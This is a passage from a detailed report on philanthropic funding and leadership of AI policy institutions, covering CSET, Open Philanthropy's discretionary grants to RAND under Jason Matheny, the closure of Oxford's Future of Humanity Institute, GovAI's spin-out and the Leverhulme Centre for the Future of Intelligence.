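Toner began with a strategic review, helped by Cara LaPointe, who arrived as the new director of analysis in the fall of 2025. The review set four priorities for 2026. CSET would do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries and continue to study how the United States can use AI responsibly for national security. It would also invest in Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract information from large collections of scientific papers and spot emerging fields, and expand its research on the security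 and governance of the most advanced AI.

The last of these is the closest to Open Philanthropy's original concerns. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a private workshop on AI systems that do AI research, which could make progress much faster and harder to supervise. The experts disagreed strongly about how likely this was, and the resulting report set out where they agreed and what evidence might settle the rest. Toner argued in her interview that such work had become easier to do well. A few years earlier, she said, analysts had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but some of those advanced systems now exist. If she is right, the funder's first reservation, that it might be too early to give useful advice, was reasonable in 2019 but mostly no longer applies.

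CSET also created an advisory board in the fall of 2025. Its six members include Alan Estevez, who used to run the Bureau of Industry and Security; Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology; and Joel Meyer, who manages part of Anthropic's business with the federal government, according to CSET. Estevez now advises companies on export controls.

These advisers know the subject and have useful contacts, which CSET may need more now that its famous founder has left. But CSET studies export controls and AI companies, and its advisers now include people with a financial interest in both. An advisory board normally has no power over research, so the advisers are less likely to suppress a report than to make readers wonder whether they did.

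CSET's donors raise a similar question. Murdick promised in 2023 to diversify the center's funding, and its published list of gifts for 2025 includes Apple, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose exports to China the controls restrict. Google.org gave at least $1 million, while NVIDIA gave less than $15,000, too little to matter to the budget.

The same list doesn't include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The funder may just have made no new gift that year, since CSET could still have been spending earlier grants. But CSET had expected that money to last through 2025. The list groups gifts by size, and they total at least $2.4 million, perhaps much more. Open Philanthropy alone had started the center on $11 million a year. Toner told an interviewer, in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*, that she was leading a team of about 50, down from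 63 full-time staff in 2023. Unless the original funder has renewed its support, she may be the first CSET director who has to find most of the center's budget elsewhere.

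## Grants to RAND to be spent at Matheny's discretion

Open Philanthropy continued to fund Matheny's work after he left Georgetown and the White House. In April 2023, nine months after he became president of RAND, it gave RAND $5.5 million, which it said was "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion". This is about the plainest form of people-based funding. Russell and Birdsall also had a great deal of freedom, but their donors had agreed on a center and its general subject before giving money.

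RAND's trustees chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), so Open Philanthropy didn't have to search for a leader.

Open Philanthropy published very little about its reasons. It said it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House, and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. For a similar gift a year later, it repeated the passage word for word, including the part that misnamed CSET as the "Center for Security and Technology". Its 2019 case for funding CSET had included reference checks and four reservations. It presumably needed less persuading after watching Matheny run CSET for two years. But it listed his jobs without saying what he had done well in them, so outsiders can't tell what it had learned.

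### The gifts

Open Philanthropy made at least seven grants on these terms, totaling $46 million. Of that, $32 million was for AI and other emerging technologies and $14 million was for biosecurity. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, it gave RAND another $10 million in September 2025 for a specific project, with no mention of Matheny's discretion. That brings the known total to $56 million, slightly more than CSET's founding grant.

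| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China center |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
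| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China center |
| No date published | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems (not at Matheny's discretion) |

Several of the dates come from Good Ventures entries, including *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The biosecurity gift was probably made between July 2022 and November 2025, because the funder announced it under its old name, Open Philanthropy, and called Matheny RAND's president.

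Matheny's discretion had limits in practice. Snyder-Beattie, who led the funder's biosecurity work, recommended the $14 million, and Matheny spent it on biosecurity. Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, recommended at least four of the other gifts, and that money went mainly to technology policy and China. Matheny could presumably have spent some of the money on an unrelated subject, such as schools, but he might not have received much more funding afterward.

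His public statements before the first dated gift make the overlap clearer. In August 2022 he named four broad priorities for RAND: dangerous new technologies, the competition between democracies and autocracies, Americans left behind by the economy, and "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the shrinking role of facts in public life. All the gifts with published uses fit the first two. He also hoped to be remembered for reducing the risk of human extinction, even by a tiny fraction of a percent. That ambition is unusual for the head of a think tank but close to his funder's.

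Still, the ideas seem to have been Matheny's own, and Open Philanthropy could have read about most of them before it made the grant. In the same interview, he recalled that during the Cold War RAND had brought together specialists in economics, languages and politics, and that no other group in America knew the Soviet Union as well. He wanted the same depth on China, and fourteen months later he put part of the $10.5 million into a China center. He had also pointed out that someone could make a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine would cost more than $1 billion.

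Open Philanthropy could also decline to make another gift if it disliked how Matheny had used the last one, a form of control it had largely given up at Georgetown. CSET's founding grant was a five-year commitment, whereas the dated gifts to RAND at Matheny's discretion came one to nine months apart. A new center would have found it hard to recruit on those terms, but RAND was an established employer with other income.

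### What the money built

Matheny used the first gift to launch a technology policy training program and a research fund that pays for information policymakers need about emerging technology and security. From October 2023 he also supported the China center and RAND's graduate school, according to Open Philanthropy. The biosecurity money paid for policy and technical research on pandemic preparedness, and for bringing people into the field. Most of the gifts included training, which was also among CSET's original goals, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish how Matheny divided the money between training and other work.

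The Technology and Security Policy Center was running before it received its own gift. Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee as its director in September 2023, eleven months before Matheny allocated it the $6 million that Open Philanthropy describes. The earlier gifts may have helped start it, perhaps through the research fund.

RAND's AI and China centers are part of its Global and Emerging Risks division. Jim Mitre, who ran the division until January 2026, had spent more than a decade in senior Pentagon posts, where he directed work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. His successor, Matan Chorev, had been a senior official on the State Department's policy planning staff before joining RAND in March 2025, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Both were former officials, much like the people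 Matheny had recruited at Georgetown.

Matheny had directed the research himself at CSET, but at RAND he had a division head and a center director between him and the researchers. The funder was therefore relying mainly on his choice of managers and on how he divided the money among them.

In addition to Open Philanthropy's grants, the Audacious Project, a joint effort by several philanthropists, raised about $38 million for Canary, a project by RAND and the AI testing nonprofit METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that about $17 million of this was for METR, which would leave roughly $21 million for RAND. That is almost half the amount Matheny received to spend at his discretion, and it shows that his units could also attract money for a defined project.

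### A new unit inside an old institution

Matheny could start new work quickly at RAND because it already had much of what a new center has to build. RAND was nearly 75 years old and had a payroll, lawyers, experienced researchers and long-standing clients in government. It had run a graduate school since 1970, so new courses in technology policy didn't need a new university. Officials already read RAND's reports, so the new units didn't have to depend on Matheny's name as CSET had at first.

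In return, Matheny had to work within rules and among colleagues he hadn't chosen. He is one of 23 trustees, who are responsible for making sure that RAND carries out its mission and uses its money prudently, according to RAND (2026). RAND's *Leadership* lists seven research divisions in the United States, including two that work for the Army and the Air Force and others on health and education. If a president neglected those divisions to pursue one donor's interests, their directors would soon complain, and the trustees probably would too. Outside auditors also examine RAND's accounts under government standards, as RAND (2026) reports.

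RAND's chief research officer sets research priorities and upholds its standards for quality and independence. In a new center, the founding director usually does all of this, at least at first. Mitre has been RAND's chief research officer since January 2026, according to RAND (2026), and he previously headed the division that houses the AI and China centers. Promoting a successful division head is normal, and Mitre knows the work well, but he must now check the independence of centers whose success he used to be responsible for.

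Funding an old institution also changes the key-person risk. If Matheny left, RAND would continue, and staff in the new units might move to other projects instead of losing their jobs. But his successor could prefer other subjects. RAND's trustees would choose the successor, as they chose Matheny, and Open Philanthropy had no formal say in either decision. When it announced the first gift, Open Philanthropy didn't discuss what would happen to unspent money if he left, although it had raised that prospect when it funded CSET.

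### The executive order and the advisers

Two Politico articles in late 2023 drew attention to these ties. In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer write AI laws each had one of the fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

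Open Philanthropy published the amounts and purposes of its RAND gifts on its website, where Senate staff later found them. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is a poor description of these gifts at least, and included no reply from Open Philanthropy.

In December, Politico reported on RAND's part in the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on October 30. The most detailed restatement is in a hostile letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz repeated Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which required companies to give the government records of how they trained powerful models and tested them for safety. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden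 signed the order.

A RAND spokesperson replied that the institute had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In another reply, which DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) attributes to the spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday, RAND said that it exists to research important topics and share that research. Drafting text for an order goes beyond what most people would call sharing research, though think tanks have always hoped that officials would use their wording.

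Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. The letter is careless, presenting AI regulation as a plan to censor Americans and wrongly calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. But the claim about the recommendations is one of its stronger points, because anyone can compare the testimony with the order. It doesn't show that RAND originated the ideas, since Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when the White House had probably settled much of the content, possibly with RAND's help.

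It's also doubtful that the gifts paid for much of this work. Cruz cited $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, the sum of a $5.5 million gift in April and a $10.5 million gift in October. The October gift came in the same month as the order, so it can't have paid for much of the drafting. Only the April gift could have, but a former White House official running RAND would probably have had access without it.

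Giving a director discretion over a grant can draw scrutiny to the director's other roles. Matheny, RAND's president, sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded and which places AI staff in agencies and think tanks, including RAND. He was also one of the five people Anthropic named in September 2023 to the trust that helps oversee the company, and Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. Critics could have focused on a specific study if Open Philanthropy had funded one, but because it let Matheny allocate the money, they had reason to look at everything else he did, and RAND had to answer for ties that were largely his.

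The criticism continued after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had used the 1970 law to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on chip exports to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper also reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

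The Examiner conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them. That is probably the best explanation of Matheny's case, since Open Philanthropy had picked him in 2019 partly because they shared goals. It is a decent answer to the charge that the funder controlled him. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that rich donors' preferences get more weight in policy than other people's, because a donor who backs someone like-minded gets that weight without giving any instructions.

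President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it, and had advised Congress to consider legislation.

### RAND's AI work in late 2026

RAND still listed Matheny as president and chief executive in July 2026. Chorev's division includes the China Research Center, the Center for AI, Security, and Technology (probably the technology center under a new name), and a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. The graduate school is now the RAND School of Public Policy and offers master's degrees in technology policy and national security policy, according to its *Public Policy Graduate Programs*.

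In *Import AI 473* (September 2026), Clark summarized a long RAND paper on how the United States should approach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. RAND recommends spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows how the technology will develop. It advises investing in AI safety, tracking the most advanced systems at home and abroad, developing ways to verify international agreements, and preparing emergency plans. The stated aims are to secure an American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. Matheny had put both concerns on his list in 2022, and they can conflict, as they did in CSET's work on China.

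The September 2025 gift for Canary would make a change of president somewhat easier. Open Philanthropy committed the $10 million for three years and restricted it to testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. If Matheny left before late 2028, his successor would take over a project that already had funding and a set purpose. Any future gifts to be spent at the president's discretion, as the earlier ones were, would depend on whether Coefficient Giving trusted the new president as much as it had trusted Matheny.

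## Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Allan Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI

As president of RAND, Matheny had authority over the institution that housed his new centers, but Nick Bostrom never had such authority at Oxford. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 as a small group inside the university's philosophy faculty, and the university closed it in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed within FHI around the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2021, Dafoe left for the AI company DeepMind and GovAI left the university. At the end of 2025, GovAI had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

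### James Martin's three-year grant

James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest donation in its history. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI staff used to say that Bostrom had won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom recalls no single turning point, according to Ough's longer version of the story in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025).

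Bostrom was about 32 and a postdoctoral fellow. He had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and had already written about existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Martin shared this concern, as he thought this century would make or break civilization. Neither of Ough's accounts mentions a rival candidate.

A funder that looked for an established reputation, as Open Philanthropy did with Russell, would probably have passed Bostrom over. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders want prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of them. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and stayed to the end, and he admits that his account is not unbiased.

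Martin's bet on FHI was small. The school that his money created at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, about £200,000 a year, and had originally committed to only three years. The school added £1.2 million for 2012–2014. By Sandberg's count, it supplied about 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016, while the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. Bostrom had the idea for the institute, and Martin influenced only its timing. Martin also spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford, but he died in 2013, before FHI began to need an influential friend.

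### How Bostrom ran the institute

Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially" and for people willing to work on questions with no settled method. He tried to protect them from ordinary academic duties. They didn't have to teach, and they held few meetings except to discuss ideas.

FHI usually offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. Sandberg explains that Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, so short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people. This approach to hiring was much like hits-based giving. But because FHI replaced most of its staff every few years, it would shrink quickly if it couldn't hire, and it needed the faculty's cooperation for every appointment.

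FHI's research topics followed Bostrom's interests and, at first, the available funding. In its early years it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union funded a project on it. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI also took on less relevant work to pay the bills. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while he was still writing it. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in 2013, three years before he had his own center.

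When a subject had matured, FHI tried to hand it to others and start something new, which was good for the wider field. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, became the founding executive director of a sister center at Cambridge. Jan Leike, another former member, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sandberg also counts Jason Matheny among FHI's alumni. But Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was low quality and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risks.

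Bostrom guarded his own time even more carefully than his staff's. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the early morning. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI and was sometimes his assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Guarding his time this way probably helped him write *Superintelligence*, but it also meant that, by all accounts, he spent little time on relations with the philosophy faculty.

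### A large grant that FHI couldn't spend

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to Sandberg. The 2018 grant was more than five times what Martin's school had provided in all those years, and the donation behind it was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. FHI started a two-year program for young researchers and paid for doctoral scholarships. It grew to around 40 people and, by Ough's account, became larger than the faculty that housed it.

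But much of the £13.3 million was never spent. The faculty had limited capacity to process appointments, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 headcount.

Research suffered too. Jan Kulveit had led an FHI project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before the second. A philanthropist offered to fund this, but the university would have found the money too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers. He gave up on the expansion.

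FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was not well received. Open Philanthropy could give Bostrom money with few restrictions, but Oxford still controlled whom he could hire with it, so backing him also meant relying on the university.

The last crisis began in January 2023, when Bostrom published an apology for an email he had written in 1996, at 23, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. A critic had found the email and was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

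### Who was responsible for the closure

Oxford has said very little about closing FHI, and its statement to Ough gave no reason. The university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research, that "the decision was made" to close FHI, and that FHI had made an important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

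Almost everything known about the faculty's behavior therefore comes from people who lost their institute, but their specific complaints are fairly persuasive. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, a serious obstacle for an institute meant to combine disciplines. Other charges are weaker. Staff suspected that the faculty had sabotaged a plan to move FHI to the physics faculty, but Ough reports no evidence beyond their suspicion.

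Criticism of Bostrom also came from inside FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of its offenses were petty, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system and traveling without risk assessments. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics, badly misjudged some of its messages to colleagues, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it.

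These admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about the faculty because they come from people with good reason to defend FHI. Bostrom, however, called the letter well-meaning but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year because it reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt.

The Global Priorities Institute, a roughly comparable center in the same faculty, also studied big questions about the future, yet it outlived FHI. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new AI lab in the philosophy faculty that promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty apparently didn't object to the subject itself, but it may have objected to FHI's methods, its management or both.

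Most likely, years of neglected relations left FHI with few allies in the faculty, and the faculty's freeze then caused most of the harm. Poor relations don't fully excuse the freeze, because the faculty could have insisted on a new manager or helped FHI leave.

FHI also had warning. At a 2019 brainstorm about threats to the institute, many staff named administrative trouble. Senior staff later discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university altogether, or hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They did none of these, partly because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

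### Allan Dafoe's group leaves Oxford

GovAI began as a research group at Yale in 2016. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a program there, which became a center in 2018. He was then an associate professor at Oxford who specialized in the international politics of AI. GovAI gives 2018 as its founding date on its website but counts from 2016 in its annual reports.

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda helped define AI governance as a field. His colleagues soon published influential work too, including Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, which corrected several popular misconceptions about the country's competition with the United States. The group became FHI's largest team. Bostrom's habit of leaving people alone probably helped, because Dafoe could build up his own staff, subject and reputation without waiting for instructions.

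In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI company, offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his position there. The team decided to create a separate nonprofit, an option it had already been considering. A nonprofit would have less paperwork and would suit a group whose members mostly worked elsewhere.

Sandberg gives a different reason for the move, writing that GovAI left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administrators. Both explanations are probably true. When GovAI gave its explanation, several of its people still needed the university's permission to take part, so it had good reason to be polite. Sandberg wrote after the faculty had closed his institute. The DeepMind offer explains the timing better, and the bureaucracy helps explain why the team didn't look for another professor and stay.

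Dafoe left GovAI gradually. GovAI first said that he would remain a co-leader. By the time it relaunched as a nonprofit, he was its president, advising the staff and working on some of the research, while Ben Garfinkel ran the organization as acting director. This change made sense because GovAI studies how governments should regulate AI companies, and one of those companies employed Dafoe. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) no longer lists him among the organization's staff or board.

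### GovAI under Ben Garfinkel

Garfinkel had been a founding member of the Yale group and had led the AI governance team at FHI, so GovAI promoted an insider, as CSET had done earlier in 2021. GovAI had about ten core staff. It kept an office in the same Oxford building as FHI, so the separation was less of a change than it might seem.

One of the first jobs GovAI advertised was for a chief of staff to take over many of the director's duties. By 2025 Georg Arndt, a former FHI project manager, held that post. Garfinkel kept adding managers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes hiring a head of operations and specialists to run recruitment and fellowships. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the independent organization, left for Anthropic in early 2023, but GovAI still called that year its most productive so far.

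GovAI took longer to become legally independent. For its first few years it worked under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, an established charity that took legal and financial responsibility for it. GovAI planned its exit in 2024 and describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organization. It also hired a general counsel in 2025.

GovAI was less independent of its main donor. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, according to the reference page *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, so Open Philanthropy had provided about four-fifths of the three funders' total. In its 2023 report GovAI promised to find a wider range of supporters. Two years later it thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many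 small donors, but it didn't publish how much each had given.

The Centre for the Governance of AI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before and slightly more than the $11 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave to start CSET. About 60% went to staff. In April it moved its main office from Oxford to central London, and its research team grew from 11 to 17 over the year.

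Much of this growth has been in training. GovAI runs three-month fellowships for people entering the field, and applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. It took 81 fellows in 2025 by one count in its annual report and 74 by another. About 60% of past fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Many of them would have found such work anyway, since a program with that many applicants can choose people already likely to succeed.

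GovAI's research is more practical than most of FHI's was. Markus Anderljung, who led policy and research, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. Another researcher, Luca Righetti, calculated that if AI let an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. GovAI's researchers also advise AI companies on their safety policies. This gives GovAI influence but makes it harder for it to be a detached critic, especially since some of its former fellows work at those companies.

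For 2026, GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, take about 100 fellows and enlarge the research team by 25–50%. It also planned new research on military uses of AI and on AI systems that do AI research. GovAI's *Team* page, which appears to be more recent than the annual report, lists John Halstead as director of research, Anderljung as principal researcher, and a new head of operations in place of the director of operations. GovAI can apparently change the people below its executive director without much difficulty, but it hasn't yet had to replace Garfinkel, who still holds that post.

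### What each founder handed over

Both founders delegated research early. Garfinkel had worked with Dafoe since Dafoe was at Yale, and Bostrom gave his senior colleagues their own teams. After the 2018 grant, FHI had groups on biosecurity, population ethics and AI governance, which could choose what to study without Bostrom's direction.

FHI's reputation was tied more closely to its founder than GovAI's was. *Superintelligence* made FHI famous but also linked it to Bostrom, so his old email damaged the reputations of colleagues who had nothing to do with it. Dafoe left GovAI before most governments cared about AI governance. When they began to care in 2023, other people at GovAI advised them and got the credit.

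The biggest difference was in relations with the university. Bostrom neglected them but never formally delegated them to anyone else. When the university suspended him, it barred him from contacting his colleagues. Ough was told that when staff asked about FHI's future, the university refused to discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director. For about seven months, nobody at FHI could negotiate for it. GovAI had also depended on one person's position at Oxford. It solved the problem by operating without the university, so Garfinkel never had to take over the relationship.

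FHI's administration relied on a few people working exhausting hours, and Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days. When she left in June 2022, the faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. GovAI built up a management team while it was still small, perhaps because its founder's departure had forced it to think about who did what. Bostrom stayed at FHI for 19 years, so it didn't face that pressure until it was too late.

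Before making a grant, a funder could ask who besides the director has authority to deal with the host university, and whether the grant can move if the university stops cooperating. In its published reasons for its grants to Berkeley and Georgetown, Open Philanthropy discusses what the university would add but says little about what would happen if the university became an obstacle.

These two cases don't show that founders should leave early. Leaving Oxford freed GovAI from the university's pay scales and hiring rules, which would have helped it under almost any director. GovAI also had only about ten people when it left, while FHI had around 40 at its peak and a large grant tied to the university. And after ChatGPT appeared, governments badly wanted advice on regulating AI, but there was no similar demand for advice on uploading human brains to computers, another of FHI's interests.

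The two cases aren't independent either. FHI lost its largest team when GovAI left during the hiring freeze, so part of GovAI's success was a loss to FHI. Oxford is also not uniformly hostile to the subject. Martin's school now has its own AI governance group, AIGI, where the longtime FHI researcher Toby Ord works, and AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* announced seven new doctoral students in technical AI governance. FHI might have survived in that part of the university under Bostrom, or in the philosophy faculty under a more diplomatic director, but nobody tried either arrangement.

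## Centers where the plan came before the director: Leverhulme and Ada Lovelace

Bostrom also led the Oxford branch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which began quite differently from FHI. The University of Cambridge won £10 million for CFI in December 2015, in a competition open to almost any subject. The Nuffield Foundation, a London charitable trust that funds social policy research, announced the purpose and budget of the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018, more than a year before the institute's first director started work. The two centers are a useful but rough comparison for the bets on Russell and Matheny, because both started with less money than CSET and Ada is mostly concerned with how data and AI affect people now.

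### The Leverhulme competition

The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports research in most academic fields, announced its competition on December 10, 2014, offering each winner up to £10 million over ten years. *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) asked for bold, "disruptive" ideas that drew on several disciplines and could transform understanding of a subject important to society. Each university could lead only one bid, so universities rejected many ideas before the trust saw them.

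Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research manager, describes how one university made its choice. Academics had six weeks to write three pages. Ten groups applied, and a panel from several faculties had to pick one, although the subjects had little in common and the criteria were vague. A center had to be unlike anything else in the world, but also realistic. When an academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the manager phoned the trust, whose staff were puzzled that anyone needed to ask.

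The rules for the second round, in 2018, are more detailed and probably similar to those for the first. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, a bid had to name a director, set out an agenda big enough for five to ten years, and avoid duplicating any existing center of similar size. At least 75% of the money had to pay for research staff. The trust didn't cover overheads, so the university had to provide the offices. There would be a review partway through, and the trust would not normally give a second grant.

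It is less clear how the trust chose among the universities' bids. *My winning proposal* (Inge, 2019), an article about a later winner at the University of York, mentions a panel. For its ordinary project grants, the trust sent each outline to one or two academic advisers, and its director then approved or overruled their advice (Fundermental, 2019). The trust presumably looked more closely at bids for a £10 million center. Either way, it had a fixed procedure but left its judges a lot of room for taste, unlike funders that add up reviewers' scores.

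### How much Huw Price counted

When the Leverhulme Trust (2016) announced its first four centers, it listed each one with the name of a single professor. Three were for forensic science, new materials and climate change. The fourth was Cambridge's, and its professor was Huw Price, a philosopher who had already been the founding director of a center at the University of Sydney. He had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where much of the work on the proposal took place, according to that centre's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. A funder openly betting on people might well have picked him too.

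The bid included other well-known researchers. The Future of Life Institute reported that Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning researcher, would help Price lead the center, and that Bostrom, Russell and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London would run its branches elsewhere. Russell's share was about a tenth of the award. A process meant to judge proposals therefore funded Bostrom and Russell, whom other donors had chosen or would soon choose as individuals. In a field this small, a convincing plan needed the few people who could carry it out, so CFI doesn't clearly show how well funding a plan works without a bet on particular people.

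But the trust couldn't assess Stephen Cave when it made the award, because he became executive director seven months later, in July 2016. Cave has a doctorate in philosophy and spent nearly a decade as a British diplomat and policy adviser before returning to writing and academia. The center launched that October. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten research projects, each with its own academic leader and most with their own postdocs. They ranged from aligning AI with human values to the effects of AI on democracy, and had no unifying theory like Russell's at CHAI.

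### Cambridge after Price

Price gave up his chair in 2020 and stepped down as academic director in October 2021, although he still chairs the center's strategy group, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*. Cave, who had helped run the center for five years when Price stepped down, now has Price's old job.

CFI's agenda has changed more than its leadership. In 2016 the trust said CFI would develop a new field of research on the long-term impacts of AI. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now lists topics that include automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI, injustice and the natural environment. Some of this fits the interests of Cave, who co-edited *AI Narratives* and *Feminist AI*. But one of the early projects under Price already dealt with the stories people tell about AI, so the change isn't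 all Cave's doing. The winning proposal seems to have constrained the center about as little as Open Philanthropy's list of possible topics constrained Russell.

CFI wanted strong links with policymakers from the start, but its effect on government is hard to trace. Its influence on AI companies is easier to see in one case. Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, a CFI associate director who studies machine consciousness, for a job titled "Philosopher" starting in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

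CFI is now one of three centers in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which lists 27 academic staff. Cave co-directs the institute, so CFI advertised for a temporary executive director to work three days a week. C2D3's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* gives a one-year term from January 1, 2026, and restricts the post to people already at the university. Rachel Adams, who founded a separate research organization on AI governance, took the job.

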